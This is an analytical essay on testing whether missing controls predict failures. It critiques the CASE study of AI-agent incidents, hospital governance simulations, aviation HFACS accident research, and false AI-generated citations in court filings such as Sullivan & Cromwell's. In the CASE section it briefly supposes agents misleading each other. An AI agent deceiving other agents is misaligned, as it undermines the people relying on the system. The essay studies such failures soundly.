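The overlap is too low for both models' labels to match the published counts, in which 43 of the 52 single-agent incidents have the operations label and 36 have the oversight label.

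1. The two models would have to agree on the operations label in at least 34 incidents (43 + 43 − 52).
2. They would have to agree on the oversight label in at least 20 (36 + 36 − 52).
3. An incident can have at most three secondary labels, so each shared label adds at least a third to its overlap. The average over the 52 incidents would be at least 0.35 (54 ÷ 3 ÷ 52).

Even if the other ten incidents had no overlap, the average for all 62 would be at least 0.29, and the reported figure is well below that. If it covers roughly the same incidents, at least one of the models must have used the oversight and operations labels noticeably less often than the published counts suggest.

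This is a serious problem for the rescued claim. The 82% figure might hold, because it requires only one secondary label of any kind, and two models' labels can meet that standard while naming different layers. But the researchers' advice depends on which layers are involved, and on the figures of 69% for oversight (36 of 52) and 83% for operations (43 of 52). A reader who had only the other model's labels might have drawn different conclusions about where companies should spend money.

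### Changing the test after the result

The researchers list the prediction about other layers among those made before coding, but they put more weight on it once the primary labels had gone against them, writing that the evidence for their thesis lay in the secondary labels instead. They judged the second prediction "supported, in sharper form", although the sharper form consists of percentages that nobody had predicted.

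Anyone who can choose between measures after seeing the results has a good chance of finding a favourable one. If a thesis is false and each of three independent measures has a 20% chance of seeming to support it by luck, the chance that at least one does is 49% (1 − 0.8³).

The second prediction was also much easier to meet. An incident supports it if any other layer contributed, and the operations layer includes missing monitoring. In hindsight, one could say that better monitoring would have caught almost any failure sooner. The researchers set no percentage below which they would reject the claim.

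The researchers also did not apply the same labels to agents that did not fail, so they cannot tell whether the operations layer's 79% involvement is high. They still read the secondary labels as confirmation that when a single agent's controls fail, the oversight and operations around it are failing as well.

The best way to check a revised hypothesis is to test it on new incidents, with a threshold set in advance. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) assembled 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in which agents failed in their dealings with people. Of the incidents with "agent" in their titles, 20 were in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only 6 were in both. Because CASE did not use AIAAIC, many of the 695 incidents would be new.

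The CASE researchers have made such a follow-up fairly easy. They published their code, their labels, the models' raw responses and the reasons for each settled disagreement, along with two failed predictions. They also reported the agreement figure of 0.173 that undermines their argument, whereas Kumar and colleagues give no figures for agreement between coders in the Agent Incident Registry. Another team could have people relabel the same 62 incidents and record whether each control was in place, missing or unmentioned, which the CASE labels don't show.

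### A control that no deployment had

Two further studies looked at what companies can buy and what they use. The researchers read the documentation of 22 products for running agents. None of the products offered full controls for the interaction layer, and only three offered partial ones.

They also scored 35 companies' agent deployments from 0 to 1 on each layer, using public case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job adverts. All 35 scored zero on the interaction layer. This was the other failed prediction, because the researchers had expected oversight to be the weakest layer most often. They use the term "Emergence Gap" for the mismatch between the 27% of failures that involve the interaction layer and the absence of controls for it in all the deployments.

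If every deployment lacks a control, comparing them can't show whether the control's absence predicts failures. Suppose 5 of the 35 deployments had suffered a failure caused by agents misleading each other. None of the 35 had interaction controls, so the failure rate without the controls would be 14% (5 of 35), and the rate with them would be undefined (0 of 0). These figures would be the same whether the controls prevent every such failure or none. The study also did not record which of the 35 deployments had failures, which a test would require.

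The four layers do differ from each other in how well companies cover them, so one could try comparing layers instead.

| Layer | Average score of the 35 deployments | Share of the 62 failures involving the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.00 | 27% |
| Oversight | 0.23 | 69% |
| Operations | 0.24 | 79% |
| Single-agent | 0.25 | 85% |

The more controls companies have in a layer, the more failures involve it. This doesn't show that controls cause failures. As the researchers point out, few companies yet run large groups of interacting agents, so there have been fewer opportunities for interaction failures. But the Emergence Gap is not evidence for the mapping, because a low score alongside a low share of failures fits at least as well with the view that most companies don't need these controls yet.

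The zeros are uncertain because the researchers scored any undocumented control as absent. They call this conservative, but they had predicted low scores, so every control a blog post left out supported their prediction. They also calculate, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 8.6% of such deployments have any interaction control. That bound holds only if companies reliably mention the controls they have. If half of the companies had such a control and 5% of those mentioned it in public, the chance of finding no mention among 35 deployments would be 41% (0.975³⁵).

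The researchers reply that poor disclosure is unlikely to explain the gap, because no products exist to fill it. This argument is reasonable for companies that buy their tools, but weaker for large technology firms that build their own.

Naik and colleagues instead graded an agent "undetermined" if their models had not seen the files needed to check a requirement. Twelve of their 30 agents received this grade.

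The finding that all 35 deployments fall in the lowest maturity band adds little to the zero scores. CASE calculates overall maturity as 0.6 times the score of the weakest layer plus 0.4 times the average of all four, and the lowest band ends at 0.25. A company that scores zero on interaction would need to average at least 0.83 on the other three layers to get above that band. Almost any company with a zero on one layer will therefore fall in the lowest band.

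### Simulations of better governance

The CASE researchers suggest simulation as a next step and cite Acharya's *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (2026) as an example. Acharya ran 750 simulations of companies at five levels of governance maturity. Those at the top two levels had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at the lowest. Unlike incident databases, the simulation includes companies without failures and varies the controls while holding other things constant. But no real company took part, so the differences between levels have to come from rules that the modeller wrote. Naik and colleagues accordingly list the model as "validated by simulation only".

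In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) simulated six months at three invented hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds. They compared four conditions: no governance, a simple register of agents, a light version of NIST's framework, and their own framework, UALM. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each hospital under each condition, for 12,000 runs in all. In the simulation, UALM cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance.

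The main assumptions were these:

- Seven kinds of trouble strike at fixed rates. In any month, for example, an agent has a base chance of 8% of drifting outside its approved role and 5% of losing its responsible owner.
- UALM detects 78% to 92% of these events at full strength, the light NIST version detects 25% to 50%, and a hospital with no governance detects none.
- UALM works at 50% of full strength in the first month and 97% in the sixth.

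UALM was bound to have fewer incidents because it detects most events, while a hospital without governance detects none. The runs could have contradicted the prevention claim only if the researchers had entered different numbers.

One of the reported results can be approximated from the inputs without running the simulation. Across the runs, UALM detected 62% to 74% of events, depending on their type. UALM's assumed strength averages 78% over the six months, and multiplying that by the assumed detection rates of 78% and 92% gives 61% and 72%.

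Prakash and colleagues also report that UALM beat every alternative on all seven of their measures, with p-values below 0.001. In a simulation, the modeller can make a p-value as small as they like by running the program more times, so these p-values are no evidence that UALM would work in a hospital.

They checked whether the result depended on their assumptions, but mostly tested ones that hardly matter. They varied how often problems occur and how fast the number of agents grows. Suppose a framework catches 80 of 100 events, and a hospital without governance catches none. If there are 150 events instead, the framework catches 120 and the reduction is still 80%. It is therefore unsurprising that UALM's advantage fell only from 60% to 56% in their worst case.

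The assumption about UALM's strength matters more because it directly scales the share of events that UALM detects. When adoption stalled at 74% instead of reaching 97%, simulated incidents rose from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month, an increase of two thirds.

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing their results as "model-based projections" and noting that there are no data yet from real hospitals using UALM. A simulation can still help with planning, for instance by estimating the damage if the central control system goes down. The researchers nevertheless advise hospital leaders that a register of agents is not enough and that they must invest in the full set of controls. This advice follows from the assumed detection rates. The pilots they propose in real hospitals would measure how often problems occur and how quickly staff adopt the framework, but measuring the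 share of events the framework detects matters most.

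## How aviation linked management failings to types of pilot error

Testing a control outside a simulation requires records of real failures, and aviation has better records than AI. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have used accident reports to examine whether management failings tend to occur with particular types of pilot error. They had no comparison group of flights that landed safely, so they compared accidents with one another. AI incident databases allow the same kind of comparison.

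### The Swiss cheese model and HFACS

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as training, supervision or a cockpit warning, and its holes are weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors by people at the front line, from latent failures, which managers, designers or regulators create and which may have no effect for years. The slices resemble the barriers in a bow-tie diagram, but Reason added that poor decisions at the top of an organisation create holes in the layers further down.

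Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned this idea into the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), originally for accidents in the US military. It has 18 categories on four levels, and each level is supposed to affect the one below.

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| 4. Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, organisational process |
| 3. Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations |
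| 2. Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, crew resource management, personal readiness, physical environment, technological environment |
| 1. Unsafe acts | Decision errors, skill-based errors, perceptual errors, violations |

Crew resource management is how well a crew communicates, divides the work and uses everyone's knowledge. A violation is a deliberate breach of the rules.

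*Routes to failure* (Li, Harris and Yu, 2008) applies the levels to China Airlines Flight 611, which broke up over the Taiwan Strait. Its tail had struck the ground 22 years earlier, and the repair had not followed the manual. At the top level, the airline had no system for auditing such work and did not train inspectors properly. One level down, it supervised its corrosion programme inadequately. At the level of preconditions, two maintenance departments failed to communicate. Inspectors then missed the damage, which was the unsafe act.

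Only some of these categories resemble missing controls. "Organisational process" includes failing to set up a safety programme, and "inadequate supervision" includes failing to provide training or enough rest. Other categories cover the weather or a pilot's state of mind. The aviation studies therefore test a looser mapping than one from missing controls to failures.

### 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force

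*Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels* (Li and Harris, 2006) applied HFACS to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002. The air force's safety unit had investigated each accident by a standard procedure, described in *Identifying Training Deficiencies in Military Pilots* (Li and Harris, 2013). Investigators gathered details of the pilot, mission, weather and radio traffic, engineers examined the wreckage, and a final report set out the causes.

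An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist read every report independently and marked each of the 18 categories as present or absent. They had trained together for ten hours and practised on two years of accidents. They had no separate mark for a failing that a report did not mention, so they marked it as absent.

Each category was then compared with every category on the next level down, 68 pairs in all. Li (2006), in *Aeronautical Decision-making (ADM) Training*, a doctoral thesis on the same accidents, lists 32 pairs with a statistically significant association. The thesis gives chi-square values, which measure how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, instead of odds ratios. But one can work back from these values and the category totals to the underlying counts. The numbers fit if the comparisons covered 509 of the 523 accidents, which is also the total of one of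 the thesis's tallies by aircraft type. For inadequate supervision and poor crew resource management, the counts are these:

| | Poor crew resource management | Not recorded | Total | Share with poor crew resource management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate supervision | 109 | 68 | 177 | 62% |
| Not recorded | 37 | 295 | 332 | 11% |

The odds ratio is 12.8, which agrees with the "almost 13 times" that Li and colleagues quote from the 2006 paper. The link between poor organisational processes and inadequate supervision has a slightly higher ratio, 13.6. These are the strongest links, excluding those that depend on a handful of accidents. The weakest positive link, between adverse mental states and violations, has a ratio of 2.0.

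Six of the 32 links are negative, meaning that one failing was less common when the other was present. For example, inadequate supervision appeared in 24% of accidents with poor resource management and 41% of those without it (an odds ratio of 0.5), although the model predicts the opposite. The thesis's tables list these six links with the rest because a chi-square value doesn't show the direction of an association.

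Negative links can arise just because the data contain only accidents. For example, 1,000 flights might include 100 with an equipment fault and 100 with a pilot error, including 10 with both. If every fault and every error causes a crash, there are 190 crashes. Pilot error occurs in only 10 of the 100 crashes with a fault, but in all 90 of the crashes without one. Equipment faults would seem to protect against pilot error, although the two are unrelated across all flights.

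The thesis also uses a stricter statistic, lambda, which measures how much knowing about one failing helps in guessing another. Only 11 links pass it, all of them positive. For example, someone who guessed that no accident involved poor crew resource management would be wrong 146 times. Someone who guessed that it was involved in exactly the accidents where supervision was inadequate would be wrong 105 times, or 28% fewer.

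The analyst sets lambda's direction by choosing which failing to guess from which, although Li presents lambda as a directional measure that goes beyond a simple association. Guessing inadequate supervision from poor crew resource management reduces the number of wrong guesses from 177 to 105, or by 41%. That is a larger improvement than guessing poor crew resource management from inadequate supervision gives, so lambda is no evidence that supervision affects crews rather than the reverse.

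### Did particular failings lead to particular errors?

The results most relevant to a control-failure mapping link preconditions to types of pilot error. The odds ratios below come from the same reconstruction.

| Precondition | Decision errors | Skill-based errors | Perceptual errors | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse mental states | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Poor crew resource management | 3.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
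| Physical or mental limitations | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | Not significant |
| Technological environment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Not significant |

The preconditions did little to predict which type of error a pilot made. In accidents where the pilot was distracted, overconfident or in some other adverse mental state, the odds of a decision error, a skill-based error and a perceptual error were each a little over four times as high as in other accidents. Violations are the main exception. They are more weakly linked to the preconditions, and Li suggests that a different mechanism produces them.

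Reason had expected a broad pattern like this. He argued that many different preconditions can lead to the same error, which makes it hard to predict which error will follow from which precondition. Li and colleagues seem right to count the pattern as support for his view, but that view does not support the claim that each missing control has its own characteristic failure.

### Civil accidents in Taiwan and Australia

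Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 41 civil accidents and serious incidents in Taiwan from 1999 to 2006, using the coders who had worked on the military reports. They found 16 significant links. Inadequate supervision was again linked to poor crew resource management, with an odds ratio of 8.3.

The highest printed odds ratio, 43, links poor crew resource management to decision errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 300 because 26 accidents involved both, 10 involved neither and only 5 involved just one. Some of the other printed ratios are wrong. For organisational processes and inadequate supervision, the paper gives 9, but its totals, chi-square and lambda all fit a table with a ratio of about 50.

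The paper describes the civil and military results as remarkably similar. However, poor resource management was associated with more inadequate supervision in the civil data, with a ratio of 10.9, and with less in the military data, with a ratio of 0.5. Both results were counted as significant links between the same two categories.

A more independent check came from Australia's accident investigator, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Its *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010) covered 2,025 civil accidents from 1993 to 2003. It criticised the earlier studies for testing one pair of failings at a time, because a link between two failings may come from a third that tends to accompany both. ATSB looked for links across all levels using logistic regression, which estimates the link between two factors while holding others constant.

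ATSB reproduced seven of the 11 links in the 2006 paper. Three others involved categories with too few cases to test, and ATSB did not find the remaining link, between crew resource management and skill-based errors. Inadequate supervision was again associated with poor crew resource management, with a ratio of 8.0 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 16.8). This link has now appeared in three sets of accidents and is the best-supported one in the HFACS studies considered here.

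ATSB concluded, however, that HFACS as a whole may have limited value for prediction. ATSB's models explained 18% to 31% of the variation in individual unsafe acts, but only 2% to 8% of the variation in supervision and preconditions.

The Australian data do contain one fairly specific link. Adverse physiological states raised the odds of a perceptual error 34-fold and the odds of a violation about tenfold, but were not in the final models for decision errors or skill-based errors. However, the HFACS definitions overlap. Visual illusions count as an adverse physiological state, and responding wrongly to a visual illusion counts as a perceptual error. A coder who reads that an illusion fooled a pilot could easily record both for the same event, which would be circular coding.

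### The same test on AI incidents

For AI, the test is whether a control is missing more often in one type of failure than in another. In an invented set of 200 incidents, for example, bias testing was missing in 60 of 100 discrimination incidents and 30 of 100 privacy incidents.

| | Bias testing missing | Bias testing in place | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination incidents | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
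| Privacy incidents | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |

The odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.43 = 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 6.3. This supports the specificity claim that missing bias tests matter more for discrimination than for privacy. If the tests had instead been missing in 45 incidents of each type, the ratio would have been 1, with an interval of about 0.6 to 1.7. That would have been good evidence against a claim that the ratio is 2 or more.

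The test can't tell us whether bias testing prevents discrimination, because that depends on how many systems lack the tests. Here are the incident rates if the same 200 incidents came from 10,000 systems:

| Share of all systems lacking bias tests | Discrimination rate without tests | Discrimination rate with tests | Privacy rate without tests | Privacy rate with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 0.57% | 1% | 1% |
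| 60% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% |
| 80% | 0.75% | 2% | 0.38% | 3.5% |

In the top row, systems without tests discriminate 3.5 times as often as tested systems and have no more privacy incidents. In the middle row, testing makes no difference to discrimination, but tested systems have more privacy incidents, perhaps because a bias test requires data on people's ethnicity or health. In the bottom row, tested systems discriminate more often and have more privacy incidents. The odds ratio calculated from the incidents is 3.5 in all three rows.

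Li and colleagues similarly warn that nobody knows how often the failings in HFACS occur on flights that end safely, and that for the higher levels it may be impossible to know. For the lower levels, they suggest using line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record errors. They also conclude that action at the top of an organisation would bring the greatest gains in safety, but accident reports alone can't support that claim about prevention.

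Accident rates before and after a change are more relevant to prevention. In their 2013 paper, Li and Harris cite a report by Diehl that accidents in US military aviation fell by 81% after training in crew resource management began. A fall that large is hard to dismiss, but a before-and-after figure can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of other improvements made in the same years.

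### When reporters ask different questions

The odds ratio of 3.5 could also come entirely from what journalists ask about. Suppose bias tests were missing in 60 of the 100 incidents of each type. Reporters ask about bias tests in every discrimination story, so all 60 cases are reported. They ask in only half of the privacy stories, so only 30 are reported. A coder who treats silence as "not missing" then marks the other 70 privacy incidents that way, 30 of them wrongly and others without evidence. The resulting odds ratio is 3.5, although the true one is 1.

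Coders can reduce this problem by recording whether each control was missing, in place or unmentioned, and leaving out the unmentioned cases. Here, 50 privacy stories would remain, 30 with the test missing and 20 with it in place. The odds that the test was missing would be 1.5, the same as for discrimination, so the odds ratio would correctly be 1. This works only if reporters mention a test that took place as readily as one that didn't, which is doubtful because a missing safeguard is more newsworthy.

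Adding a second control, such as a privacy assessment, helps account for some stories containing more detail than others, but it doesn't correct for which controls reporters ask about. If they ask about bias tests in discrimination stories and privacy assessments in privacy stories, each control will seem to be missing mainly in the failure type the mapping links it to. The data would then match the mapping perfectly because the mapping is based on the same assumptions that guided the reporters' questions.

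Drug-safety monitors face similar difficulties. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects, but these reports leave out everyone who took the drug without trouble. To calculate a reporting odds ratio for a drug and liver damage, for example, analysts divide the odds that a report of liver damage names the drug by the odds that a report of another side effect names it. A high ratio is a reason to investigate the drug, but it doesn't measure the risk of taking it. News coverage alone can raise the ratio, because doctors who have read that a drug may harm the liver are more likely to report such cases.

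### Low agreement between coders

Coders using HFACS must make difficult judgements, such as whether supervision was "inadequate". They agreed well on the military accidents, with kappa ranging from 0.44 to 0.83 and exceeding 0.60 in 14 of the 18 categories. For the civil accidents, half of the categories had a kappa below 0.40, which Li and colleagues describe as poor.

They reply that kappa can be misleadingly low when a category is very rare or very common. This is true of adverse physiological states, which appeared in one accident and had a kappa of zero even though the coders agreed on 95% of the reports. But it doesn't explain the kappa of 0.37 for inadequate supervision, which appeared in 63% of the accidents. All four supervision categories were below 0.40, and 12 of the 16 links involve at least one category with a kappa that low.

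The true links may not be stronger than the measured ones. Random disagreement between coders usually makes links look weaker than they are, but the errors here may not be random. The same person judged every level of an accident from the same report, and a coder who has just marked the supervision as poor may be more likely to see poor teamwork too. The coders also settled their disagreements in discussion. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* (2023) warns that subjective differences can influence how people classify both the errors and the conditions behind them.

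### Many links tested at once

If none of the 68 pairs in the military data were associated, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Li found 32, so chance can't explain most of them. The Bonferroni correction, the standard way to guard against chance results, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0007 here. Based on the printed chi-square values, 21 of the 32 links would still pass.

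Some of those values are unreliable, however. The link between organisational climate and supervisory violations has a chi-square of 61, which would normally all but rule out chance, but it depends on just two accidents in which both failings occurred. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.001, so this link would narrowly miss the significance threshold.

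Li and colleagues corrected for multiple tests in the civil study by requiring a p-value below 0.001, but six of their 16 links have chi-square values slightly too small to meet that requirement. In a sample of 41, only very strong associations can pass such a strict threshold, so the published links will tend to look stronger than they really are.

Other fields have used the method less cautiously. *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system*, a study of medical errors, lists 17 links between levels, four of them with p-values of 0.048 or 0.049. Correcting for those 17 tests alone would leave only four other links significant. A researcher who tests 20 AI controls against 10 failure types has 200 pairs and should expect about ten false alarms, so naming a few pairs in advance is much better.

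### Investigators find what they look for

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), after studying eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual rests on some model of how accidents happen. The model determines which causes investigators consider, and so what they ask and what evidence they collect. An investigator who believes that accidents begin with management will interview managers and find failings there, while one who doesn't may look no further than the pilot's error.

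Findings varied widely across the HFACS studies. Coders recorded a failing in organisational process in 61% of the Taiwanese civil accidents and 15% of the military ones, but ATSB recorded only 16 cases in 2,025 Australian accidents. Australian management was surely not so much better as to explain the difference. Much of the Australian flying was in small private aircraft with little organisation behind them. ATSB also notes that it did not investigate every accident reported to it, and higher-level causes are harder to identify without an investigation.

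Uneven investigation can also create false links. Thorough reports record more failings of every kind, so any two failings will seem to go together. Suppose investigators look closely at 100 accidents and find poor supervision in half and poor teamwork in half, with no connection between the two. They look briefly at another 100 and find each failing in a tenth, again with no connection. In the combined 200 accidents, the odds ratio between the two failings is 2.4.

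A reasonable reply to Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel is that a fixed classification makes investigators consider the same factors each time and counteracts their personal biases, an argument Li and colleagues cite from Reinach and Viale. Investigators without a checklist still have an unstated model of accidents. The model also didn't dictate the results, since 36 of the 68 military pairs showed no significant link and six links ran in the wrong direction. But the classification can't be neutral evidence for Reason's theory, because its levels come from that theory. Coders looking for failings at four levels will usually find some, whether or not the higher ones caused the lower ones.

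It is unclear whether anyone has run this test, with named controls and a prediction made in advance, on AI incident data. The study of 480 incidents came close but made no such prediction. AI researchers would also start with weaker records than Taiwan's air force had, which investigated all its accidents using one procedure.

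## False citations in court filings from a law firm with an AI policy

The coders in the aviation studies marked each failing as present or absent. Two categories are too few to describe a control that an organisation has but doesn't use, or uses without success. The Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described such a case in unusual detail in a letter to a New York bankruptcy judge.

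### The filing and the firm's safeguards

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the opposing lawyers, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out errors in it. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026), apologised to the court. He wrote that the errors included AI "hallucinations", in which AI tools invent citations, misquote authorities or produce legal sources that don't exist.

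The firm attached a schedule of corrections with 42 entries. Some fix small errors, such as a wrong page number, while others replace quotations that do not appear in the cited cases, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026). Only 21 of the entries concern the motion, and the firm attributed some of those errors to people. The other 21 concern five other documents, and the firm does not believe that AI caused those errors. Futurium's *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*, a commentary on a European Commission website, nevertheless describes all 42 as AI-generated errors in the motion. A coder who relied on it would at least double the number of AI errors.

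Sullivan & Cromwell described three safeguards:

- Training: lawyers must complete two modules before they get access to generative AI, and the firm tracks who has done so. The modules tell them to "trust nothing and verify everything".
- A checking rule: the office manual requires lawyers to check everything they receive from an AI program independently, including case citations.
- Citation review: separate policies require a proper review of legal citations, whether or not AI produced them.

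The firm told the judge that its AI policies "were not followed" and that its citation review did not catch the errors. It did not say who drafted the motion, which tool they used or who reviewed the citations. The firm also had good reason to present its safeguards as strong, because the judge could sanction it.

### Four states of a control

A citation check that failed to stop a false citation could have been in any of four states.

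| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Absent | The firm had no rule requiring a check |
| On paper | The firm had a rule, but its lawyers did not follow it in practice |
| Bypassed | The lawyers usually checked, but skipped this filing |
| Ineffective | Someone checked this filing and missed the error |

Only the first code describes a missing control in the strict sense. Coding news reports also requires a fifth code for controls the reports don't mention, as coding the 480 AI incidents did.

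Sullivan & Cromwell had all three safeguards. If the letter is accurate, the citation review was ineffective. The training probably was too, since the lawyers had to complete it before using the firm's AI tools. The checking rule was either bypassed or not enforced.

A coder has to name the control before choosing its state. The subheading of Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* is about the standard review process, which failed to detect the inaccuracies. Someone who read only that would code the whole case as ineffective, while someone who read only the firm's admission about its AI policies would code it as bypassed. The first code is right for the review process, and the second is right for the AI policies.

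We need evidence about other filings to tell whether the firm's lawyers usually followed its rule on checking AI output. If an audit of 100 other AI-assisted filings found that lawyers had checked 95 of them, they usually followed the rule and someone skipped it in April. If they had checked only 5, the rule was in the manual but lawyers rarely followed it. The firm re-reviewed its other filings in the Prince case and found no more AI errors, but this is weak evidence because the lawyers may have checked those documents carefully or written them without AI.

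### How the coding changes the result

Take an invented comparison of 200 court filings drafted with AI, half of which contain false citations.

| State of the citation check | Filings with false citations | Filings without |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 30 | 30 |
| On paper | 20 | 20 |
| Bypassed | 30 | 10 |
| Carried out | 20 | 40 |

The check was ineffective in the 20 filings in the bottom left cell. The odds ratio depends on which of these states the researcher counts as a missing check.

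| Counted as missing | Odds, with false citations | Odds, without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 30 to 70 | 30 to 70 | 1 |
| Absent or on paper | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 1 |
| Absent, on paper or bypassed | 80 to 20 | 60 to 40 | 2.7 |
| All of these, plus ineffective | 100 to 0 | 60 to 40 | Infinite |

The first row shows no difference between firms that have a rule and firms that don't. The third shows fewer false citations in filings that someone checked than in filings that nobody checked. Both results are correct, and a managing partner could conclude that a rule achieves little unless people follow it.

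The third row is hard to fill in with real data, because firms rarely reveal a skipped check unless something goes wrong. If the citations in the April motion had been accurate, nobody would have written to the judge. If the researcher doesn't learn of the 10 bypassed checks among the filings without false citations and records them as carried out, the odds in that group become 50 to 50 and the ratio rises from 2.7 to 4.

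The last row can't provide evidence against the mapping. Every filing with a false citation counts as lacking the control because the control did not stop it. The ratio would be infinite even if checking were useless or made false citations more common. This is circular coding again, and it is an easy mistake to make because, in hindsight, a review that missed a misquoted statute hardly seems to count as a review.

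A critic could fairly reply that a policy nobody follows is not a control. Above the Law writes that law firms' talk of safeguards "feels like empty PR talk" and that nothing replaces people who go through the citations line by line. ISO/IEC's definition of a control also supports this reply, since an ignored policy doesn't modify any risk.

A researcher can accept this and group paper policies with absent ones, as in the second row. But the evidence that nobody follows the policy has to come from somewhere other than the failure, such as an audit or a log of completed checks, and the comparison group needs the same scrutiny. The claim can then still fail, as it does in the example, where the ratio stays at 1. One skipped check at a firm that normally checks would not qualify. (Safety certificates raise a similar question, because a company can hold one without adopting the practices behind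 it.)

### Collections of false-citation cases

Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Above the Law put it at over a thousand cases in April 2026, and Futurium reported 1,333, up from around 90 a year earlier. Neither breaks down the total by whether the filers had rules or checks, so these counts can't be used to work out how often a control was missing.

The Futurium commentary argues that governance frameworks don't reach the problem, because the count grew while the frameworks multiplied. But the count would also rise about 15-fold if lawyers used AI in 15 times as many filings and made mistakes at the same rate. Like the AI Incident Database, the collection tends to leave out errors that a check caught in time.

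Individual cases give some hints about the filers' controls, though most are consistent with more than one state of those controls. The New York Times' *裁判でAIを使ったアメリカの弁護士4人に｢罰金｣処分* (2026), a Japanese-language article, covers four American lawyers whom courts fined over invented cases. One said he had not known that AI could make up precedents. That suggests an absent control, since any serious training would have told him, but his firm may have offered training that he never took.

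The law firm Richards Layton & Finger apologised for AI errors in a Delaware filing, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. The judge later fined one of its lawyers $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. The failure to verify doesn't show whether the firm had no rule requiring checks, had one only on paper, or had one that was bypassed. Judges mostly need to know whether the lawyer checked, and have less reason to ask what the firm's policy required.

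In another Delaware case, the local counsel might have caught the errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute. A coder could classify his review as bypassed if he didn't read the brief, or ineffective if he did.

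The clearest example of an ineffective check is the corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising a brief with AI without verifying its citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

### What US federal agencies report about their controls

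Court cases start with a failure, so a collection of them provides no base rate. The US government's AI inventory could in principle supply one, because it lists agencies' systems whether or not anything has gone wrong. Dos Santos and Mosconi (2026), in *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, analysed 1,757 federal deployments from the inventory, alongside the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Most of the deployments reported approval by an internal review, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. Dos Santos and Mosconi call this "governance theater", and found that sorting systems into risk tiers did not fix it.

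The size of the fraction depends heavily on the denominator. For the 2024 inventory, the White House budget office (OMB) asked about impact assessments, independent evaluation and monitoring only for uses that could affect people's rights or safety (*Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*, 2024). Martorana, writing as the federal chief information officer, put these at about 13% of the total (*AI in Action*, 2025). Agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of them and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

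Agencies had to report whether an impact assessment had been done for 13% of the 1,757 systems, or about 228. About 183 of these had one, which is 80% of the 228 but 10% of all systems. The other 1,529 may or may not have had one. Dos Santos and Mosconi did look at risk tiers, so this does not refute their finding, but anyone who uses the inventory to calculate a base rate has to separate systems without an assessment from those whose agencies did not have to answer. OMB also told agencies to list planned and retired uses, and a planned system can't yet have monitoring in operation.

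"Approval" must also be interpreted carefully. One question on OMB's form asks whether information about the system has been "made available for review and feedback within the agency". An agency could truthfully answer yes even if nobody had read that information. Another question asks about an authority to operate, which is a real security approval, but Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that this approval may be for a larger system that includes the AI.

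Dos Santos and Mosconi also report that surface approvals were associated with more deployment and substantive safeguards with less. Safeguards may slow a project down, but agencies may also reserve them for risky projects that would have moved slowly anyway. The study measured whether a system went into operation, not whether it later failed, so the result doesn't test whether safeguards prevent failures.

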